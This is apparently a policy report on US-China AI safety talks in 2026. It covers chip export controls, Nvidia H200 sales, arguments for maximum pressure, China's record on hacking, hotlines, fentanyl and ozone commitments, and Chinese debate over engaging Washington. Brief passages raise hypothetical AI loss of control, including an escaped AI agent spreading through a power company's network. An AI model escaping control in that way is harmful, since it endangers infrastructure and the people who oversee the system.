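Washington is also responsible for this arrangement, because Trump gave both subjects to Bessent. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council also wrote the November chip rule. The department that leads the American side of the safety talks therefore helps decide which chips China can get.

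### The H200 sales

The United States also mixed the two subjects in its handling of Nvidia's H200 chip. During the May summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. If all had bought the maximum, China would have received about 750,000, or 15 times as many Nvidia chips as DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025.

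American officials gave inconsistent accounts of whether the chip approvals were part of the summit. Greer said chip controls were not a major topic. Trump first said the H200 hadn't come up, then said it had, and that "something could happen on that". The approvals don't prove that Washington was trading chips for safety talks, since Nvidia also wanted the sales. But because Washington licensed chips during the summit, it can't easily object if Beijing links them to everything else discussed there.

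Chinese companies then bought few of the chips. Nvidia had delivered none by late May, the Fudan researchers write. In November Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders" and said China was trying to build its own chips, AsiaOne reports. This doesn't fit the charge very well, because Beijing should have welcomed these chips if access to American chips were its main reason for talking.

The weak orders for the H200 have other explanations. It is not Nvidia's best chip, and Chinese companies could rent better ones abroad at the time. The January 2026 rules also made it less attractive by giving the US government a share of the revenue and requiring the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Beijing may want reliable access to the best chips while refusing to depend on older ones that Washington could cut off. The weak orders are therefore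 evidence against the idea that Beijing will trade safety promises for any chips it can get, but it may still want the controls lifted.

### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

McGuire, who expects Beijing to use the talks to extract technology, made his case just before the May summit. He thinks Chinese leaders' greatest fear is falling further behind the United States, not a terrorist with a dangerous model. China is only eight months behind, and its leaders believe they can catch up. A serious safety agreement would probably limit Chinese development, so accepting one now would mean giving up a race they might still win.

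Chinese views of arms control make McGuire more pessimistic. Leading Chinese military strategists have described it as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China also never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which he believes taught American and Soviet leaders to take shared dangers seriously.

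He sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude:

1. Washington could loosen export controls, let China catch up, and hope that it then keeps its promises.
2. Washington could close every gap in the controls, including smuggling, rented chips and sales of chipmaking equipment, and widen its lead to 18 or 24 months.
3. Washington could leave things as they are and wait for an AI crisis frightening enough to change Chinese minds.

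McGuire rejects relying on Chinese goodwill or on a disaster, so he favors maximum pressure. He would still hold safety-only talks in the meantime because they could build relationships that later negotiations will need. Once China is far behind and afraid of American AI, he expects it to accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on the United States. He also thinks China would be more likely to comply then, since better American models could help detect and punish cheating.

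### Would a wider gap make Beijing more willing?

This is the weakest step in the argument, and some of McGuire's own evidence counts against it. If Chinese strategists think the Soviet Union declined because it made concessions to a stronger rival, they should be especially reluctant to make concessions when they are far behind.

Nuclear history suggests that a country that is behind may accept a warning system while refusing anything that would keep it behind. China has had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States since its first test in 1964, and it has refused limits on the grounds that the larger powers should cut first. The Soviet Union was well behind in 1962. It agreed to a hotline and a partial test ban the following year, but didn't agree to limit its long-range missiles until 1972, when it had roughly caught up.

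McGuire could reply that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a small nuclear arsenal can still deter an attack, while a country two years behind in AI might have no defense. That risk would give Beijing more reason to bargain, but also to steal models or prepare for a conflict. The race model of Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues likewise suggests that a country becomes less willing to pause as it falls behind.

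Widening the gap would also take time. If tighter controls slowed Chinese developers to half the American pace, the gap would grow by half a month every month. It would take 20 months to grow from eight months to 18, and 32 months to reach 24. Counting from the November rule, the gap would reach 18 months in July 2028 at the earliest, and McGuire doesn't expect an effective agreement before then unless there is a crisis.

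Critics of pressure make a different objection, that it will simply end the talks. So far it hasn't:

| American step in 2026 | Chinese response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Closing gaps in chip rules, by early June | A demand that Washington correct its practices | Plans for AI talks continued |
| Accusing six companies of distillation, September 8 | A denial | The first session took place 12 days later |
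| Telling civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, October | "Resolute opposition" | The presidents met in November as planned |
| Restricting chips in overseas data centers, November 16 | A threat of countermeasures | The presidents discussed AI three days later |

China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports the October protest. In the November threat, China's Commerce Ministry said it would act if Washington persisted, but also asked for a return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

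This record supports McGuire's claim that Washington can tighten controls and talk at the same time. It is less useful as a test of maximum pressure, because the H200 remained on sale and the November rule exempted systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, adds that the rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. Beijing had a separate reason to stay friendly, since the tariff truce, as Ng reports, runs only until January 10, 2027. None of these steps produced a Chinese offer to limit AI development, which is what McGuire ultimately wants.

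The case for export controls doesn't depend on Beijing becoming more cooperative, though. A wider gap would also give American companies more time to repair software, which Washington might reasonably want.

### Keeping chips off the agenda

MacCarthy and Schonander agree with McGuire that the talks should leave out export controls, but they disagree with him about what the talks are for. McGuire hopes for an eventual agreement that limits both countries, so he has to ask what would make Beijing sign. MacCarthy and Schonander don't want a negotiation at all, so under their plan Beijing would have no safety promise to trade for concessions.

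They use the 2024 nuclear statement as an example. Each president already thought keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons was a good idea, and neither did it as a favor to the other. Their officials negotiated when and how to say so. Beijing may also have wanted to look responsible, but that didn't make the policy less useful.

Sheehan, who argues for safety in parallel, also rejects any trade of chips for safety. Mixed motives are tolerable on this view because the benefit comes from what the specialists learn. A Chinese developer can use a better way to contain an AI agent even if the officials who arranged the meeting mainly wanted good publicity.

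MacCarthy and Schonander would apply the same rule to Washington. American officials shouldn't use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, for example by pressing Chinese companies to stop releasing open-weight models. Beijing would see that as another form of export control. The two sides could still work on making open models safer.

The plan is hard to carry out while Bessent and He are responsible for both subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts in the two governments to be in regular contact, with the backing of senior officials. Those experts could meet separately from the trade negotiators on a fixed schedule, so that neither government would have to decide after each new chip rule whether to hold the next session.

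## Does China keep agreements and answer crisis calls?

A fixed schedule of expert meetings would be another agreement between governments that often accuse each other of breaking agreements. McGuire writes that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. He doesn't list the cases, but at least one supports him. In 1992 China assured Washington that it would follow the main international guidelines on missile exports, and in 1993 the United States imposed sanctions after concluding that China had sent missile technology to Pakistan. Advocates of engagement cite cases where Beijing kept its commitments, and Chinese writers reply that Washington withdraws from agreements.

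### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an agreement on hacking in Washington on September 25, 2015. The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) gives the terms:

- Neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking, if the intent was to give companies a competitive advantage.
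- Each would respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity coming from its territory.
- Senior experts would discuss rules for how states behave online.
- Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well the requests were going, and would set up a hotline for disputes about them.

The ban didn't cover spying for national security, which both governments consider normal. Burke (2021) points out in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* that the presidents also never said how to distinguish commercial theft from security spying. Much advanced technology has both civilian and military uses, so a hacker who steals it can nearly always claim a security purpose.

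Beijing agreed under pressure. American prosecutors had brought the Westinghouse hacking charges in May 2014, and by the summer of 2015 Washington was preparing sanctions. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat* that Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate before the sanctions could spoil Xi's visit.

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) is the best public measurement of what happened next. FireEye, an American security company, studied 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them on American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that monthly intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

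The agreement doesn't explain all of the fall in Chinese hacking, which began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. FireEye attributed the fall to Xi's reorganization of the military, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, just before the deal. FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

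The count is also an imperfect test of whether China kept its promise. FireEye mostly sees what happens to its own customers, and hackers who become better at hiding disappear from its figures. It counted break-ins for every purpose, including the security spying that the agreement allowed. Thirteen groups were still breaking into company networks between September 2015 and June 2016. One of them gathered data on navigation software from an American technology company, and that data might have helped a Chinese manufacturer, the Chinese military or both.

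### When did the promise break?

American experts disagreed about this for some time. In April 2018 the Washington think tank CNAS found fairly little evidence of hacking that obviously broke the agreement's literal terms (CNAS 2018). That July James Lewis, a cyber policy specialist, said most people thought the deal was holding (Mitchell 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*). The same month, the head of American counterintelligence said the deal had produced only a "lull" (Defense One 2018).

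By the end of the year the accusations were much firmer. An Australian study found that China was clearly or probably breaching its agreements with the United States, Australia and Germany, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said in November that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the 2015 deal. In December, according to *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, prosecutors accused two men of working with China's Ministry of State Security to break into companies that store other companies' data. The alleged victims included mining, biotechnology and car manufacturing firms, where a security motive is harder to see.

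The men have not stood trial, so the charges are untested in court. But the indictment dates this campaign from about 2014. If that is right, the campaign was under way while FireEye's count was falling, so some of the apparent improvement probably came from hackers getting better at hiding.

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement to win credit for a change it was already making, moving the work from easily detected army units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have complied while relations were good and stopped complying when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and investment restrictions. Burke adds that Xi may have seen the agreement as a personal promise to Obama. Burke also thinks Washington blurred the distinction it had asked Beijing to respect, because under Trump it began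 to describe economic security as national security.

American tariffs on Chinese goods did not begin until 2018, so the dates in the indictment favor the first explanation, but they don't rule out some real restraint in between. Chinese hacking in Russia's defense, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in early 2016, according to figures from the security company Kaspersky that the Council on Foreign Relations cites, so some groups may have shifted to other targets. Nobody can settle this from public data. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored intrusions against technology firms to groups linked to China, but that figure doesn't separate commercial theft from spying.

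The two governments held three ministerial meetings by December 2016 and one more, under a new name, in October 2017, then let them lapse. As of July 2018, Washington had not publicly used the agreement's procedures to signal a violation, according to Mitchell (2018), *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. It is therefore hard to say whether a formal complaint would have worked.

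A limit on AI development would have the same weaknesses as the hacking ban. Beijing would have to give up something valuable, its developers could cheat in private, and officials would argue about which models counted as dangerous. The 2026 incident channel is more like the 2015 hotline and ministers' meetings, which required Beijing to give up little.

### Unanswered calls

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defense ministries since 2008. Chinese officials have accepted American holiday greetings over them, and Bill Clinton once used the presidential line to ask for help in dissuading Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons, RSIS (2023) reports. In a crisis, Americans have usually found it difficult to reach anyone, by these links or any other route. Most of these cases come from Freeman and McFarland (2026), in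 *Seatbelts for Speeders*:

| Crisis | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| American planes bomb China's embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| American and Chinese military aircraft collide, 2001 | The US ambassador calls the Foreign Ministry | An answer after 12 hours |
| Chinese ships surround an American surveillance ship, 2009 | Military officials seek to talk | A conversation about 24 hours later |
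| A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone, 2016 | Radio messages ask for its return | The crew acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| Beijing fears an American attack before the US election, 2020 | General Mark Milley calls his counterpart | The general takes the call and Milley reassures him |
| Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan, 2022 | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin try to reach their counterparts | No contact |
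| An American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon, 2023 | Austin requests a secure call | Beijing declines |

The 2009 case comes from Fortune (2023). Journalists and officials remember unanswered calls better than answered ones, so the table may exaggerate the problem, but the refusals are well documented. After the balloon incident, China's Defense Ministry confirmed that it had refused Austin's call. It said the American use of force had "failed to create a proper atmosphere", according to The Washington Times (2023).

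The 2001 collision between an American and a Chinese military plane is the most instructive case. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed without permission on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Washington already had a direct line to Beijing. Eisenman concludes that the problem was China's failure to answer, and that American officials drew the wrong lesson when they asked for more lines. Diplomats did resolve the crisis with a carefully worded letter of regret, but much more slowly than a hotline is meant to allow.

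Beijing also suspends contact as a punishment. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, it canceled several military dialogues, along with cooperation on climate and drugs. Xi agreed to restore the military contacts in November 2023, and in September 2024 the American commander for the Indo-Pacific spoke to the Chinese general responsible for the South China Sea. Freeman and McFarland see a regular cycle in which China cuts contact during a crisis and negotiates new channels afterwards to repair the relationship. If so, China's willingness to set up an AI channel in a year of friendly summits is weak evidence that it would answer calls on that channel when relations are bad.

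### Why Beijing doesn't pick up

Chinese strategists have explained some of this behavior. Many think hotlines make the United States bolder, because American pilots may fly closer to the Chinese coast if they know a phone call can keep an accident from escalating. Others see silence as a useful way to apply pressure. Wang Xue of Nanjing University, quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, writes that China deliberately delays and refuses calls to show resolve.

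Crisis calls also go unanswered for bureaucratic reasons. A Chinese official who talks to Americans before the leadership has agreed on a position takes a personal risk, and agreement can take days. The Jamestown analysis describes several stages of approval and a 48-hour window for responding. The Pentagon naturally calls China's defense minister, who isn't a member of the commission that commands the Chinese military.

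Jamestown concludes that Beijing answers crisis calls only when it fears escalation. The 2020 call fits this pattern, and so do the hotlines on the disputed border with India, where local commanders can speak immediately because soldiers there have killed each other. This is fairly reassuring, but it would be dangerous to rely on. Chinese leaders might misjudge how close a crisis is to escalating, and American officials can't tell whether Beijing is silent because it is calm or because it is angry.

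The seatbelt argument seems weaker for AI, because Beijing gains nothing when an American company loses control of a model. But a Chinese official could still suspect that American hackers would take more risks if Washington could always call afterwards and blame an escaped AI agent. The approval problem applies fully, because a reply after 48 hours might be useless if an agent were spreading through a power company's network.

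That problem is partly fixable. Freeman and McFarland favor a text-based line on which a junior official could confirm receiving a message without replying to it. The Indian example suggests connecting the people closest to the problem, which for AI would mean specialists with advance permission to exchange technical facts while their leaders decide what to say. Neither government has announced such an arrangement.

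### The nuclear talks that stopped

In November 2023 American and Chinese officials held their first talks on nuclear arms control in nearly five years. The two governments had promised only to talk. American officials suggested ways to reduce the risk of an accidental war, and later complained that the Chinese side hadn't given a substantive response. In July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry said it was suspending the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

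Beijing announced the suspension itself, so the evidence for it is strong. The suspension shows that China will give up talks about a shared danger to make a point about something else, and it is the best argument for expecting the AI dialogue to end the same way. But China was also rapidly enlarging its nuclear arsenal and had less to gain than Washington from talks about transparency, so it gave up something it didn't much want. Four months later, Xi agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, so stopping one nuclear conversation evidently didn't keep Beijing from making progress in another.

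The AI talks have so far survived disputes over chips and distillation, but nobody knows whether they would survive a large arms sale to Taiwan. Harding reports that in September 2026 a White House review was still holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion.

### North Korea

In Force Distance Times, de la Bruyère and Picarsic cite the sanctions on North Korea, which China voted for and says it enforces. The G7, the European Union and three other countries still had to ask China to stop helping banned petroleum products reach North Korea, and the two writers say the request achieved nothing.

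China has enforced UN sanctions on North Korea less fully than it claims but more than its critics suggest. After the Security Council tightened sanctions in 2017, China's reported imports from North Korea fell by nearly 90% in a year. Enforcement later weakened, and UN investigators used satellite images and shipping records to document illegal ship-to-ship transfers of fuel and coal, some in Chinese waters. China wants to restrain North Korea's nuclear program, but it wants even more to prevent the country from collapsing.

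This is closer to a promise to control AI companies than to a hotline. Beijing would have to police private firms that profit from breaking the rules, and it might lose interest once its relations with Washington soured.

### Fentanyl and ozone

Advocates of engagement have a good example in fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths. Chinese chemists used to evade the law by slightly altering the molecule each time Beijing banned a version. In December 2018 Xi promised Trump that China would control all fentanyl-type drugs as a class, and the rule took effect on May 1, 2019. American officials soon saw direct shipments from China fall sharply.

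American deaths from synthetic opioids still doubled, from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022. Chinese suppliers had switched to selling the ingredients to Mexican gangs, who made the drug themselves. Xi had kept his promise, but it didn't cover the ingredients. Beijing then suspended cooperation on drugs over Pelosi's visit, resumed it after the 2023 summit and added controls on three more ingredients in 2024. An AI agreement that covered particular models or methods could fail the same way, because developers can alter a model even faster than chemists can alter a drug recipe.

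The ozone case is more encouraging. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, China had agreed to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions of the gas had been rising for several years. Using air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan, researchers traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly around two provinces. Beijing inspected factories and tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

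Chinese factories broke the country's promise on CFC-11, foreigners detected the violation from abroad, and the government largely fixed the problem. The government's choice was easy because substitutes already existed and China as a whole gained nothing from a few foam makers' savings.

No monitoring station can detect a secret training run in this way. But if Beijing promised that Chinese developers would not publish open-weight models with certain abilities, American evaluators could download the published models and check compliance.

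### American withdrawals

Chinese writers answer the skeptics by listing commitments they say the United States has not kept. In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, to which China was a party, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. It has also left the Paris climate agreement twice, both times under the same president. In 1982 it said it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually, and Beijing cited broken American commitments on Taiwan as part of its reason for suspending its nuclear talks with the United States.

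Leaving an agreement openly differs from cheating on it through secret hacking, because the other side has notice and can adjust. Some withdrawals also had a good reason. The United States left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, and its NATO allies agreed with the accusation. Still, the Chinese complaint is serious for any AI agreement that takes years to produce benefits. The next American president could end it, and Beijing would have shared its test results or slowed its companies for nothing.

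### Which promises held

China does not keep every promise that outsiders can check. Promises to buy American goods are among the easiest diplomatic promises to check, because both countries publish trade figures. In January 2020 China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years, but by the economist Chad Bown's count it bought none of the extra. The pandemic only partly explains this. Harding sees signs of the same problem with the farm purchases that Beijing promised in May 2026.

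| Promise | Cost to Beijing | Can outsiders check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control fentanyl as a class | Low | Fairly easily | Kept, but suppliers got around it |
| Stop making CFC-11 | Low | Yes | Factories broke it, Beijing largely repaired it |
| Buy $200 billion of extra goods | High | Yes | Broken |
| Enforce sanctions on North Korea | High | Partly | Kept for a while, then only in part |
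| Stop hacking for commercial gain | High | Hardly | Probably broken, after an apparent lull |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear launches | Low | Hardly | Unknown |

How much Beijing has to give up to keep a promise seems to matter more than how easily others can check that it has. Checking helped most where Beijing had little to give up, because a government already willing to act could then see where its own companies were cheating. But six cases are very few, and the ratings of how much Beijing had to give up are judgments. Once a promise has been broken, it is easy to decide that keeping it would have required a lot.

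By that standard, a promise to test whether AI models can help people make pathogens has a reasonable chance of being kept, and a promise to stay behind the United States in AI has almost none. It is harder to judge whether China would answer a crisis call. Answering has almost no downside on an ordinary day, but during a confrontation Chinese leaders may think it gives away an advantage.

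## What is the argument inside China about engaging the United States?

Whether Beijing keeps a promise about AI, or answers a call, depends partly on what Chinese leaders want from the talks. The leaders rarely say what they want, but Chinese diplomats, scholars and columnists wrote a lot about the talks in 2026. Most favored talking, though they disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Even among those in favor, many suspected that Washington would use safety rules to keep China behind.

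### How much a censored debate can reveal

After Xi agreed to the talks in May 2026, Chinese newspapers were unlikely to print articles calling them a mistake. Chinese sceptics instead write about American motives or the terms China should insist on. Someone who opposed the talks altogether would have to keep quiet or make the same arguments. The published debate therefore probably understates opposition to the talks. It may also exaggerate hostility to the United States, because criticizing Washington is usually safe.

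Some Chinese outlets are better guides to official thinking than others. The People's Daily is the Communist Party's own newspaper, and its foreign policy commentaries are about as close to an official view as articles get. Global Times, which belongs to the People's Daily, is more combative and prints columnists whom the government can easily ignore. Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, often signals official policy thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). In *PLA Daily translation*, the translator explains that editors at the armed forces' newspaper check its contents against military and party positions. These checks exclude open dissent, but not every article states a policy. The translated article, about how human-level AI would change war, appeared on page 7.

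Several of the scholars advise the government or used to work for it. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor, chairs a government committee of experts on AI governance. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank, has close ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Such experts don't speak for the government, though they help shape the debate, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a collection of reactions to the Beijing summit from the newsletter aisafetychina.

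Comparing what these people write in English and in Chinese is a rough way to check whether they mean it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua told English-speaking readers in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that AI safety was one of the few areas where the two countries could still work together. She isn't saying this only to please foreigners, because her essay in a Tsinghua collection published in Chinese that June also calls AI safety a subject for cooperation that the two countries shouldn't neglect.

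Admissions that don't flatter China are also stronger evidence than complaints about America. Cai Cuihong, who studies AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, conceded in a 2026 China Daily article, *Shared safety responsibility*, that the United States still has an advantage in multiple fields.

Published writers contradict each other, and occasionally Xi, which is the clearest sign of a real debate. In June a Global Times columnist called it absurd to fear that AI threatens human survival. In July Xi made AI safety one of the four parts of his speech in Shanghai, and said AI must always remain under human control.

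### Why some Chinese experts want talks

Ambassador Xie Feng's advice to "check brakes before setting off" is the best-known Chinese remark in favor of engagement. Xie, who also spoke of a "race to the top" on safety, was recommending precautions and said nothing about slowing down AI development. Few Chinese advocates go further, but Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a 2023 open letter asking all developers to pause work on the most powerful models for six months.

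Advocates have at least four different reasons for wanting talks, which would lead to different conversations.

Some in China fear what American companies are building. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials were increasingly anxious that Anthropic's Mythos could be used against their country, and that they asked why Anthropic wouldn't let China use it for normal purposes. In the summer of 2026, China's industry ministry warned that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send information about users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent, according to a post by Yuyuan Tantian (2026). Alibaba then banned its employees from using Claude, Xiao writes.

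The American military worries Chinese officials too. In March, Defense Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin responded to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. In *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (2026), he objected to letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, and called for humans to stay in charge.

The talks don't address this fear very well. Bessent wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and researchers at Fudan University observed that this moved the discussion away from what the two governments might do to each other. A Chinese official who mainly fears the National Security Agency would gain little from an agreement about non-state actors.

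Other advocates fear that people will lose control of AI, whoever builds it. Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Xue co-wrote a 2024 article in Science, along with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. CICIR made a similar argument during the Beijing summit, citing Mythos and the International AI Safety Report, an assessment that Bengio leads. CICIR warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

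These views closely resemble those of Western advocates, partly because the same people keep meeting. Fu, for example, signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing in 2024. Fu, Xue and Zeng may be sincere, but their views are weak evidence of what officials who don't attend such meetings believe. CICIR's essay is somewhat better evidence because of whom the institute serves.

A third reason is to steady the whole relationship. In September the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the AI talks "integral" to stable relations, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Cai argues that when either country seeks security through a technological lead, it makes both less secure.

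Chinese military experts have a narrower interest in stability. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reviewed 58 articles by Chinese officers, defense engineers and academics. The experts expected AI to help find and strike targets, but also to undermine strategic stability, and they worried that cyberattacks could disrupt command systems. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) adds that Chinese defense experts fear AI will make it harder for Beijing to control military crises and benefit from them. This fits Beijing's habit of leaving crisis calls unanswered. A government that uses crises to apply pressure needs to control how far they escalate. It could therefore favor limits on AI in weapons without wanting calmer relations in general.

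Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, has the most detailed plan for AI and nuclear weapons. He would ask Britain, France and Russia to join the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima, and would have China and the United States work out how to assess and control the risks in practice. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead.

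The last reason for engaging is international standing. CICIR contends that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead the world toward effective rules. Guo, by contrast, said that the United Nations should be the main channel, and Cai warned against a closed club of technological powers. Beijing wants to be one of two leading powers and also to speak for everyone else, and its writers haven't really reconciled these aims.

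The mixture of reasons matters because regular meetings that produce nothing technical can satisfy an official who wants stability or standing, but not one who fears loss of control. Americans who came away from Geneva disappointed may have met the first kind of official.

### Why others suspect a trap

The fullest published case against American safety proposals is an opinion article in Global Times by Chen Jing (2026), *AI巨头喊“刹车”，小心被算计*. The title warns readers to beware of a trick when AI giants shout "brake". Anthropic had just reported that its models wrote more than 80% of its code. It had called for a global mechanism to slow or even pause frontier development, in case AI systems that improve themselves escape human control. Chen replies in four steps:

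1. Anthropic had a motive. Three days before publishing, it had secretly filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of $965 billion. Warnings of doom make its products sound powerful.
2. The danger isn't real. AI that improves itself is still speculation, and people make the important decisions about design, goals and review.
3. The burden would be unequal. Rich countries industrialized first, then proposed limits on carbon emissions that made latecomers pay to develop. Limits on AI models and computing power would likewise leave latecomers buying the leaders' products.
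4. Cheap open models threaten Western companies' high prices, so those companies have a commercial reason to want strict rules.

The second step became less convincing about six weeks later, when the Hugging Face incident came to light. But the third step doesn't depend on the second, because a limit can be both necessary and unfair.

The comparison with carbon limits is weaker than Chen suggests. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding cuts only for developed countries, so China's economy grew for years without a binding limit. An AI agreement could also limit the leading country first. Still, McGuire's plan to seek limits once China is far behind is fairly close to what Chen fears.

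A commentary from Fudan University on the same Anthropic proposal is more careful. It also discusses how Anthropic has built its image around safety, but it includes a condition that Chen leaves out. The proposed pause would apply only if leading developers in several countries stopped together and others could verify it. China would therefore have to agree.

#### Arms control as a struggle

McGuire quotes Chinese strategists on arms control using the word "struggle" (*douzheng*). The Chinese word is common in party language and can describe a campaign against poverty, so it shows less hostility than the English suggests. But there is good evidence that Beijing has long suspected that arms control favors the strong. In 1963 it denounced the partial nuclear test ban as a fraud meant to preserve the existing powers' monopoly. It tested its own bomb the next year, and in 1992 it joined the Nuclear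 Nonproliferation Treaty, which recognized it as a nuclear power.

Similar suspicions appear in civilian writing about military AI. In a 2023 Tsinghua report, *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi argue that developed countries use "soft rules" (norms without legal force) to build up their own advantage.

Beijing has responded by trying to write rules itself. The Chinese government's November 2025 white paper on arms control was its first on the subject to include a chapter on emerging fields such as AI, according to Jiang in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda* describes how Beijing presented itself in 1995 mainly as a country that restrained its own weapons, but by 2025 claimed to be a leading promoter of international arms control.

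The rules Beijing proposes would be easy for it to follow. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, China said that major powers shouldn't use AI to seek "absolute military advantage", which would mostly constrain whichever country is ahead. It also said that efforts to limit the spread of military AI shouldn't hinder innovation, a condition that protects countries trying to catch up. The submission already called for humans to control weapons, so if Xi did make the pledge on military decisions that Bessent described in November, he conceded little beyond what Beijing had endorsed before.

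Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, want China to build up its ability to fight with AI while promoting global rules for it and looking for common ground with the United States. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which covers 59 defense articles, finds that other Chinese experts see AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the American military. Those experts have a reason to reject limits on development.

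#### Development first

Chen's complaint about latecomers is part of a broader argument that China must put economic development first. Asia Times reports that Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, says the country's great advantage is its many factories and uses for AI rather than building the largest model.

This argument is more compatible with safety agreements than it sounds. A factory trying to reduce defects needs a cheap, reliable model, but rarely the most capable one. If Zhu is right, limits on frontier models would harm China's economy less than limits on chips would. But his argument also suggests that frontier safety isn't a priority for people who share his view.

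#### American bad faith

Chinese writers most often cite the chip controls as proof that Washington doesn't mean what it says about cooperation. Other examples in People's Daily Online (2026) include a bill in Congress to restrict work with Chinese research institutions and an American lobby group that paid social media influencers to portray Chinese AI as a threat. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University told the outlet that such campaigns are meant to produce tougher sanctions and protect American companies' market share.

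A better example is Bessent's own remark to Reuters, quoted by the Fudan University researchers, that Washington would put American best practices and "U.S. values" into AI models, then "roll those out to the world". Chinese sceptics accuse Washington of wanting almost exactly this.

Yet distrust rarely leads these writers to reject talks. Li Yan of CICIR told People's Daily Online that Americans exaggerate a Chinese threat to justify containment, though Li also called for deeper exchanges with the United States on AI. Advocates of engagement share Li's suspicion. Cai supports exchanging methods for testing models, but says China wouldn't accept being "folded passively" into rules that Washington wrote alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange.

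### The People's Daily commentary and the Yuyuantantian conditions

The People's Daily published its main statement on the talks on June 1, 2026, about two weeks after the Beijing summit. The commentary called AI a "new frontier" for US-China cooperation and said the world didn't want an "AI Iron Curtain" dividing the technology into rival spheres (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). It blamed "some people" in the United States for turning AI into a weapon through chip controls, investment restrictions and limits on cloud computing.

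Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) highlights the demands in this commentary. But Tian describes these demands as complaints, and the newspaper didn't say Beijing would stay away until Washington met them. Blaming "some people" also let the newspaper criticize American policy without criticizing Trump. In July it printed another commentary, by Huan Yu Ping (2026), which repeated the case against zero-sum thinking and called for fair and inclusive global rules.

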